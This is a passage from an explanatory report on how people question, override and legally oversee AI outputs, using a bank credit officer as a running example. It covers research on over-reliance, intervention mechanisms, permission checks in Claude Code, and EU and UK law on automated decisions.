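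The experiment measured document quality and included no planted errors for people to find, so it cannot show whether either approach made them better at questioning Copilot. It does show that a procedure can take up time people need for the work itself. If a bank required its officers to discuss every score with a colleague, arranging the meetings could take up time they need for reading accounts.

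### Authority and colleagues' support

Senior managers say they have considerable freedom to disagree with AI. For *Dancing with the algorithm*, Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis (2025) emailed ten open questions to 1,256 top managers at large Italian companies and analysed 122 sets of answers. The researchers call these interviews, but the respondents completed them alone. The researchers then discussed the findings with two focus groups, one of five academics and one of five senior managers.

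The respondents said they kept discretion at every stage of a decision. While preparing one, some withheld certain data from the AI or insisted on a working override. When evaluating its output, they decided how to frame the problem and which questions the AI could address. One wrote that "we compare it with previous outcomes and expert judgment", which provides independent evidence. Some organisations kept "why-not logs", in which managers recorded why they rejected a suggestion. When deciding, some managers left the AI out of the final discussion or refused to adopt a recommendation they could not explain. Afterwards, they let AI carry out routine work within set limits, but kept strategic and ethically sensitive decisions for people.

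These answers show what senior managers believe they do, or would like to do. Nobody observed them overriding a recommendation or checked whether their overrides were right. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and 88% of participants described themselves as advanced users of AI. The division into stages is also loose, since Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis use one manager's remark about constantly auditing the AI's work as evidence for both the first stage and the last.

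Seventy percent of the respondents were top managers and the rest were executives. They could set the AI system's limits themselves, which a credit officer cannot do. Even they described constraints, and one wrote that "Politics shapes what we allow AI to do". A junior employee who disagrees with a system her director has championed may face much stronger pressure.

There is less direct evidence on whether supportive colleagues make people more willing to dispute an output. A 2001 study by Edmondson and colleagues, cited by Farach and colleagues, found that surgical teams adopted new technology more effectively when members felt safe enough to learn from errors. The study was about adopting technology rather than disputing its outputs. Social pressure can also encourage bad objections, as it did among Almog's freelancers when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. Colleagues can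 help only if they care about the reasons for a disagreement, rather than simply admiring people for challenging the AI or for going along with it.

### Can managers lose the judgement they need?

A manager who can now question AI outputs may become less able to do so if she relies on AI instead of thinking for herself. Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues make this argument in the *Academy of Management Review*, according to the University of Bath press release *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026). They are concerned with "managerial phronesis", the practical wisdom that managers develop through experience, reflection and dealing with people.

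Managers who ask an AI instead of finding things out themselves can lose the knowledge they need to question its answers. Lindebaum and colleagues call this "epistemic de-skilling" and expect it to be most likely under intense time pressure. For example, a manager who has to settle a dispute between two employees by noon might ask a chatbot what to do instead of talking to them both. She gets a usable answer but learns nothing about either person. If she does this often, she will know less about her staff when the next dispute arises, and will be less able to notice that the chatbot's advice does not suit them.

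One argument is that AI tools can strengthen managers' judgement when managers know they will have to justify their decisions. A manager who must defend her choice in front of two employees, for example, cannot just repeat a chatbot's advice. Because AI systems often explain their answers poorly, she has to work out for herself why the advice is right, and may discover that it is not. On this account, opacity can be useful because it prompts her to do this reasoning.

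The paper presents a theoretical model and does not measure managers' judgement. One objection to its hopeful half is that a manager who has to justify a decision might look only for reasons to agree with bad advice and then defend it well, like some people in di Prisco and Dello Russo's experiments. It also matters which decisions she has to justify. If a bank demands written reasons only when an officer overrides the score, agreeing becomes the easier choice. To encourage the reflection that Lindebaum and colleagues describe, the bank would also have to ask for reasons for some of the decisions where the officer agreed.

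The long-term evidence is thin and mostly indirect. *How to read Mathematics?* (2026), a study guide, quotes the conclusion of research by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues on people who wrote essays with or without a language model. Over four months, those who used one "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". That fits the pessimistic half of the theory, but writing essays is a different skill from judging a recommendation about a loan or an employee.

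Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed professionals for much longer, but could not tell whether the radiologists came to accept more of the AI's flagged clots through learning or through habit. Researchers would have to test how well the radiologists read scans without the AI to find out whether their own skill had declined. There appears to be no such study of managers. A bank could start one by having its officers assess a few dozen old loan files each year with the score hidden, then comparing their decisions with what the borrowers repaid.

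## Which intervention mechanisms let people change an output or the system behind it?

A credit officer who has found an error still needs a way to correct it. Suppose the turnover figure behind the 0.31 score is a year old. She might enter the new figure and have the model score the business again, or ignore the score and approve the loan. She might also report that the model uses old figures for every business of this kind, which could help later applicants even if it does little for this one.

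| What changes | Mechanism | At the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The moment of judgement | Deciding before seeing the output, enforced pauses | The screen hides the score until the officer records her own decision |
| A single output | Correcting an input, adjusting, rejecting, escalating | She enters this year's turnover and the model rescores the business |
| A running process | Pausing or stopping an agent | She holds back a refusal letter that software is about to send |
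| The system | Reporting a pattern, changing a threshold, retraining, withdrawing | The bank stops using the model for seasonal businesses |

### Deciding before the output appears

The gentlest mechanism delays the output without changing it. The officer's screen could hide the score until she has recorded a decision, or for half a minute while she reads the accounts. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*, because it interrupts a quick, intuitive judgement. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the standard reference, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a bank's officers will probably dislike such a step even if it works.

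Later experiments are less encouraging. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Answering first gave them little protection against bad advice, which they followed about as readily as good advice. They abandoned 94 of the 203 correct answers (46%) that were followed by a wrong suggestion, and corrected 200 of the 481 wrong answers (42%) that were followed by a correct one.

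Participants then saw the suggestion again with one of six kinds of support. Accuracy rose significantly among those who saw how confident the AI was, but not among those who had to answer reflective questions about its suggestion. Only 18 people received each kind of support, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the questions. (The paper's summary and its detailed results disagree on whether written or visual explanations raised accuracy.)

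Another approach has people work through a decision in stages. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who checked ten factual claims. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim and was right on seven. Some participants judged the whole claim and then saw the verdict. Others first judged each part of the claim against supporting documents, and some of these also rated how useful each document was. Final accuracy was 71% for people who judged whole claims, 66% for those who judged the parts first, and 62% for those who also rated the documents. The last group reported significantly more mental effort than the others.

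He and colleagues conclude that working in stages can help when the AI's advice is misleading, but their results on the three claims the AI got wrong are mixed. People who judged a claim's parts first did better than people who judged whole claims on one of the three (25.8% correct against 9.3%) and worse on another (14.5% against 33.3%). Both groups averaged about 34% across all three. Among those who worked in stages, people who judged the parts more accurately also reached better final answers, but this may only be because careful people do well at both.

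On this evidence, a bank has little reason to put every file through extra stages. Recording the officer's first decision is still worthwhile, because it takes only a click after she has read the file, and the bank needs the record anyway to measure whether she relies on the AI appropriately.

### Adjusting a single output

An officer who receives a score might correct the data behind it, adjust it, reject it, or pass the case to someone with more authority. Some bank staff have few of these options. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States about AI at work, including five bankers or loan officers who used automated underwriting, software that approves or refuses loans. Two branch managers described customers who were refused loans because of bankruptcies that had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers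 thought the refusals ignored these circumstances, but the system gave them little opportunity to record an exception, add context or change the recommendation. They still had to explain the refusal to the customer. The sample is too small to show how common these restrictions are.

Letting people adjust an output can also make them more willing to use it. The classic evidence comes from experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), which used a statistical model well before today's AI. Participants predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They knew the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making predictions, they chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Some of those who chose the model could change its forecasts within limits.

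| What people could change in the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Any ten of the twenty forecasts | 73% | – |
| Each forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Each forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts because more of them used it. In a third study, those who could adjust it were also more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

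A change of two percentiles can do little to correct a forecast that is off by 17.5 percentiles. Being allowed to make that change persuaded people to accept the model, but as a way of fixing errors it was close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. If a bank declines loans above a risk of 0.30, an officer who can move any score by 0.02 can reverse the decision at 0.31 but not at a mistaken 0.45. Participants in these experiments also had no facts about the students that the model lacked, so the results provide little evidence of how well people adjust an output when they have additional knowledge.

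### Do overrides improve results?

Two field experiments in shops tested what happens when people do have such knowledge. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha let merchants at a car-parts retailer override the decisions of a data-driven tool. Overrides lowered profitability, by 5.77% in the later published version. Merchants did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, but better on products whose sales were growing. This is probably because a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know why customers have started asking for it.

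The later experiment let people intervene earlier. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare-parts chain where merchants could change the forecasts an algorithm used to manage inventory but left the rest to the algorithm. Across 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone.

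These were separate experiments, so they do not prove that correcting an input is better than overriding a result, but the idea is plausible. A merchant who expects higher demand can contribute that one judgement and leave the calculation to the algorithm. An officer who enters a newly signed contract lets the model weigh it against the rest of the file, but if she overrides the score, she has to weigh everything herself.

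The direction of a change may matter too. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 sales forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved forecasts for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when large. Optimism could explain this pattern, because a planner who hopes for good sales would raise a forecast on weak evidence but lower it only on strong evidence.

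People who overrule a hiring test are often wrong to do so. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The data from after the test was introduced cover 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. The ratings helped predict how long workers would stay. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These differences are sizeable, given that half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

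Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant the test rated higher went unhired. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test did not capture, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. Instead, their hires left sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for applicants' ratings. At the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions were not linked to higher output either. The study was observational, and its data do not include job offers, so a manager whose higher-rated applicants all turned her down would appear to have made exceptions.

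Local knowledge seems most useful when the system has little relevant data and the person knows a specific fact, such as that a contract was signed last week. A good impression of someone is a weaker reason to overrule the system. Managers who overruled the hiring test presumably had good impressions of the people they hired.

### Intervening without switching the system off

Between accepting an output and shutting down the system, there is a range of temporary measures. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls a system intervenable if its interface lets people see what it is doing, change its behaviour for one case or a limited time, and return it to normal easily. (Herrmann reserves the word "intervention" for such temporary changes.)

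Truck drivers could use such an interface. Their brake assistants sometimes brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch the assistant off and forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time, then switch it back on and signal that it was working again.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels according to how much mental effort they take. At the bank, they might look like this:

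| Level | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rejects or delays a decision until something changes | Hold the file until the new accounts arrive |
| 2 | Changes the decision in this case | Approve the loan despite "decline" |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for this case | Enter the new contract and rescore the business |
| 4 | Changes them to see what happens | Raise the turnover figure to find out how much it matters |
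| 5 | Changes them for a type of future case | For three months, send all flood-damaged businesses to a person |
| 6 | Changes several connected cases | Decide on a supplier and its main customer together |

At the fourth level, an officer can change one figure at a time and watch the score, which gives her some insight into a model whose scores come without reasons. Herrmann derived the order of the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested that order. According to Herrmann, individual controls of this kind exist, but nobody has built a complete intervention interface. There is therefore no direct evidence that one would improve decisions.

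### Pausing or stopping an agent

Timing matters more with an AI agent, because it keeps acting while the officer does something else. A bank's agent might request missing documents, draft a decision and email it to the applicant. To stop a refusal from reaching the applicant, the officer has to change the draft before the agent sends it.

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asked by default for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Most of the requests probably concerned harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

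A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated AI check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

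The testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful with their own files at risk. That cannot explain why they became less careful during a session, though boredom with a paid task might. Anthropic published the results to justify making the automated check the default in Claude Code, and in October 2026 it announced the same default for most Claude apps on several paid plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

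Experienced users tend to supervise by interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Yet users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

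A higher rate of interruption is not a reliable sign of closer scrutiny, although Anthropic takes the increase as a sign of active monitoring. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which fits Anthropic's interpretation. But in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help. The data also do not show how often users failed to stop a harmful action. On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, although it may not have asked at the right moments.

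Evidence about programmers may not apply to credit officers, but it suggests where a bank should put its checkpoints. An officer who must confirm every document an agent opens will soon confirm them all without reading. She could instead approve a list of the applicants the agent is about to refuse, with its reasons for each, before it sends any letters. Users' readiness to reject plans does not prove that they read them more carefully, because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command, but a plan at least gives them something substantial to judge.

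### When the same exception keeps recurring

Someone who sees outputs one at a time may not notice that they share a fault. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues about software that assigned staff to work stations. He wanted to know why one of three people on the same shift was "always, always at the bar". He guessed that it depended on speed but could not find out. No single assignment was obviously wrong, so he would have needed several weeks of assignments and the criteria behind them to contest the pattern.

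A loan officer in the same study had a similar problem. The system approved a loan for one of two friends in very similar situations and refused the other, and he could not tell them why. Either decision might have seemed reasonable on its own, and only comparing them raised a doubt.

Correcting cases one at a time also leaves many errors in place. Suppose a bank's model treats every recent bankruptcy as a sign of bad management and, after a flood, wrongly declines 400 sound businesses in a year. If officers override 30% of these decisions, 280 owners still go without a loan. Whether an owner gets one depends on whether their officer notices the error. With 40 officers, each makes only three such exceptions on average, too few for an officer to see a pattern.

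Herrmann therefore wants organisations to record every intervention and the reason for it. If the same intervention keeps recurring, they should consider a lasting change to the system, which Herrmann calls reconfiguration. The software might suggest a change based on the records, or users might make small adjustments themselves or propose a change for technical staff to carry out. People should make the final decision and tell everyone who uses the system about it. After the flood, the bank might change how the model treats bankruptcies, retrain it on newer data, or withdraw it for the affected districts.

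Herrmann also suggests using recorded interventions to retrain a model. The evidence on overrides shows that this is risky. If the firms in Hoffman and colleagues' study had retrained the hiring test to imitate their managers' exceptions, they would probably have made it worse. A log shows where people disagree with a system, but the bank needs data on outcomes to find out which was right.

Managers have to coordinate interventions, because one person's intervention can disrupt someone else's work. A supply-chain analyst complained to Lee and colleagues that ignoring the AI's output "breaks everything for everyone else". Herrmann recommends that managers set rules for who may intervene and when, and inform the people affected. They should also check whether past interventions were reasonable and whether temporary changes last too long.

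Rules alone will not make people use their right to intervene, so an organisation can allow overrides and still get very few. Herrmann argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice, which depends heavily on conventions that colleagues develop among themselves. One recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the AI has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

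### Redesigning the credit decision

A bank could combine these mechanisms in one procedure. Suppose it receives 1,000 loan applications a month. It sends its officers the 300 with scores near the threshold and a random sample of 60 others, and openly automates the rest. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

The officer first reads the accounts without seeing the score. She records "approve" or "decline" and how sure she is. She receives files that scored on both sides of the threshold, so receiving a file does not tell her what the model recommends. This step takes the most time, and officers may resent it.

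The screen then shows her the score, the bank's threshold and the model's record on similar businesses. It also lists the main inputs, each with its date and a link to the source document. Checking them takes her about three minutes, but the bank has to pay developers to build the display and keep it accurate.

If an input is wrong, the officer corrects it, attaches the evidence and has the model score the business again. Officers may look only for corrections that produce the decision they want. The bank should therefore record the score before and after each correction to see whether an officer's corrections always move scores in the same direction.

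If the decision-maker still disagrees with the recommendation because of a fact the model cannot take into account, she overrides it and writes down the fact and why it matters. She also gives reasons for agreeing with the model on a random selection of files.

A second officer reviews the overrides, mixed with some decisions that followed the model, without knowing what the first officer decided. This may delay an applicant by a day or more. If the two officers disagree, a credit manager decides.

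Every month, an analyst compares earlier overrides with what happened to the loans and looks for recurring reasons. Loans take time to go bad, so the audit will mostly cover decisions made a year or more ago. To judge overrides that declined a loan, the bank has to lend to a small random sample of the businesses it declined this way.

| Step | Files a month | Minutes per file | Hours a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
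| First judgement | 360 | 10 | 60 |
| Checking the output and its reasons | 360 | 3 | 18 |
| Correcting inputs | 36 | 20 | 12 |
| Recording reasons (42 overrides, 42 agreements) | 84 | 5 | 7 |
| Second review (42 overrides, 18 agreements) | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Audit | – | – | 16 |
| Total | | | 128 |

At $60 an hour, the staff time would cost $7,680 a month and average less than eight minutes per application. If each mistaken decision costs the bank $10,000, the procedure would recover that cost as long as it prevents at least one more mistake a month than it introduces. The software and the losses on the sample loans are additional costs.

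The audit will take a long time to produce clear results. If half of the 42 monthly overrides approve a loan, the bank will need a year to collect about 250 approvals, and must then wait to see how those loans perform. It may find that overrides based on new contracts usually turn out well, while those based on a good impression of the owner do not. It could then stop accepting impressions as a reason, as far as the law lets it limit an officer's discretion. The bank can use recurring reasons much sooner. If officers across the bank keep citing the flood, it can investigate within weeks how its model treats bankruptcies.

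## Does the law give human reviewers real power over AI outputs?

A bank can let its credit officer correct or overrule a score, but the bank can also withdraw those powers unless a law requires them. In the European Union, the two laws that matter most here are the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of data about people. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it.

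### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that score people's credit or help select job applicants. *Providers* develop these systems and *deployers*, such as banks, use them.

The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

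- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Understanding and interpreting belong to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, while overriding and stopping are forms of causal power. Some of the requirements are weaker than they look. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still be swayed by it, as the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial were. A provider might also argue that a table of past default rates enables a credit officer to interpret a score, although she could not learn from the table why this business scored 0.31.

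The European Commission's text of *Article 26* separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An officer whose manager reverses all her overrides arguably lacks the necessary authority. But the duty falls on the bank, and neither article gives the officer herself a right to have an override stand.

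The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 gives credit officers no comparable veto.

Human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met the law's other requirements, so the reviewer is not supposed to be the main protection against a bad model. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that other articles of the law cover risk management, data governance and accuracy.

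### Which duties apply in December 2026?

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027, instead of August 2026, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028.

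| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff's AI literacy | Applies, but weaker since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers make high-risk systems possible to oversee | Starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers give overseers authority and support | Starts 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
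| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | Formally applies since 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisations explain and limit fully automated decisions about people | Apply |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations provide safeguards for fully automated decisions | Apply |

The amended Article 4 requires organisations to take measures that support AI literacy, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A bank could probably comply by running a short course, even if its officers became no better at spotting a wrong score.

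Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system whose decisions it must explain.

Older systems may remain exempt for longer. The Act applies to systems put on the market before the high-risk rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are exempt too. A bank could therefore install a scoring model in 2028 without these duties if another customer had bought the same model before December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so an authority with a model like the one in the Dutch childcare-benefits affair would have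 more than three years left.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps updated, reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Providers therefore have no official standard for judging whether people can effectively oversee a system.

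### Whose decisions are covered?

The credit officer's loan to a small business may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the rule on credit scoring as covering the evaluation of people rather than companies, so a system that assesses only companies' accounts is not high-risk. According to the draft, this holds even when the bank checks the credit of an owner who is backing a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

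The draft is less clear about unincorporated businesses. It counts sole traders as natural persons in their commercial activity, but one of its examples excludes a system that scores the owner of such a business using only business data. The officer may therefore not be protected by Articles 14 and 26 even after 2027, although a colleague who decides on mortgages will be.

A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by requiring a person to approve each output, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. But what a person does can matter when a provider claims an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks. For example, an AI system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

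That example assumes that officials will read the full reports, which is what oversight rules are supposed to ensure. An official with forty files may read only the summaries. If a summary leaves out the one fact that would have qualified a patient for help, the exempt system has decided the case, even though the official is formally free to read everything.

### When is a score already the decision?

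Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

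A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign every decision. But 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated their score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to people with poor scores in almost all cases.

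The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the lender's refusal counted as the only decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender usually does not know how the agency calculated the score. The agency would know but would not have to explain it, because it would not count as having made a decision.

The ruling does not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. An override rate would be a poor test on its own, because it does not show whether the overrides were right. A lender could also appear less dependent on the score by reversing a few declines at random, without deciding any application more carefully.

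### The British test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, the use of personal data to predict or evaluate something about a person. Ministers can specify in regulations when human involvement is meaningful.

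Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had described meaningful involvement in its guidance on AI and data protection. Under this guidance, reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation, weigh other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the decisions may count as solely automated. So a UK bank needs evidence of what its officers do, as well as a policy that lets them disagree.

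In SCHUFA, the EU Court considered how strongly the final decision depended on the score, while the British test is based on what the reviewer contributed. The two tests will usually give the same result, but they could differ for an officer who reads every file carefully and nearly always finds that the score is right. Her involvement is meaningful, but her decisions look the same as if she had signed them without reading the files.

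EU law forbids significant decisions that are solely automated unless an exception applies. The UK now generally permits such decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The UK still sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

### Applying the tests to the credit officer

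If the applicant is a company, neither version of the GDPR protects it, because both cover only personal data about living people. The table is therefore for a sole trader whose own financial records are used in the score. It compares the officer as first described with one who follows the redesigned procedure.

| Test | Officer who signs what the screen shows | Officer in the redesigned procedure |
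| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: does the decision draw strongly on the score? | Very probably | Probably not, if her own first judgement carries weight |
| UK: is her involvement meaningful? | Probably not | Probably |
| AI Act, if it covered her: does she have competence, training, authority and support? | She lacks authority and support | Probably, if she has been trained |

These are predictions about how a court or regulator would apply the tests. The officer who only signs could be very good at lending and still fail all three, because the bank gives her no way to act on what she knows.

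The redesigned procedure openly automates 640 of every 1,000 applications. If those applicants were individuals, the bank would need one of the EU's exceptions and would have to offer them human intervention. If 5% of the 640 asked for it, an officer would have 32 more files to review, which would take about seven hours a month at 13 minutes each. The bank could easily handle that, so the right to a human review need not prevent automation.

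### Can people do what the law expects of them?

All these tests assume that a person with enough information and authority will correct an AI's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies and found little support for this assumption. Some of the policies restricted fully automated decisions, while others emphasised officials' discretion or required meaningful human input.

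Green argues that people mostly cannot do what oversight policies require of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to judge an algorithm's quality even when it comes with an explanation. He concludes that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed system seem safe. An agency can adopt an algorithm it might otherwise have had to reject, because an official will check it. When the algorithm fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the official.

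He proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that their planned human oversight can work. The public should be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the system. A bank does not answer to voters, but a regulator could ask it for the same evidence, such as results from the tests of appropriate reliance described earlier.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for human reviewers besides catching errors, including taking responsibility, justifying a decision and treating the person affected with dignity. It criticises laws that put a person into the process without specifying that person's role. A rejected borrower may reasonably want a person to hear her case even if that does not make the decision more accurate. But these other roles do not justify a law that relies on the reviewer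 to prevent wrong decisions.

Sterz and colleagues' account suggests another reply, that oversight can work under the right conditions, as it did for the spare-parts merchants and the clinicians reading spinal X-rays. Green's argument allows for such cases, since he asks for evidence that oversight works in a particular setting. The remaining dispute is mainly about who has to produce that evidence and whether an organisation may use the system in the meantime. Under the AI Act, a provider has to design a system that people can effectively oversee, but Article 14 does not expressly require an experiment with the people who will oversee it.

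### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would counteract a discriminatory AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received discriminatory recommendations from a generic system, and others received recommendations from a system programmed to be fair. The researchers also studied decisions made without AI, and afterwards held interviews and workshops with some of the participants, experts on fair AI and policymakers.

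The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Without AI, their choices showed less gender bias but still reflected their individual biases.

Suppose recruiters choose between a man and an equally qualified woman 100 times, and follow 80% of a system's recommendations whether the system is discriminatory or fair and whomever it favours. If the discriminatory system recommends the man 60 times, they choose him 48 times on its advice and 8 times against it, or 56 times in all. Their overrides reduce the gap between men and women from 20 choices to 12, but only because they reject recommendations for men and women at the same rate. Overriding the fair system in the same way would leave the choices evenly balanced.

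These professionals were free to reject the recommendations, so a right to override would not have changed the result. They may not have known there was anything to correct. If two applicants are about equally good, a recommendation to hire the man looks reasonable, and the discrimination shows up only across many decisions.

In the interviews, professionals also said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. Article 26 could help if employers took "support" to include such guidance. The experiment did not test professionals who had received it, so it cannot show that oversight under the AI Act will fail. But it supports Green's view that an organisation should fix a discriminatory system rather than rely on reviewers to correct for it.

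### The applicant's right depends on the reviewer's power

The officer has the power to challenge an output as part of her job, but the applicant, who has a right to contest the decision, is outside the bank and needs to know enough about the decision to dispute it. Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person subject to a solely automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

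The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the applicant must be able to understand which personal data the system used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it may be enough to tell the applicant how the result would have changed with different data. The sole trader might therefore only need to be told how the result would have changed with different cash reserves.

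A company cannot withhold the information simply by calling it a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The ruling removes some of the secrecy that Burrell identified as a source of opacity.

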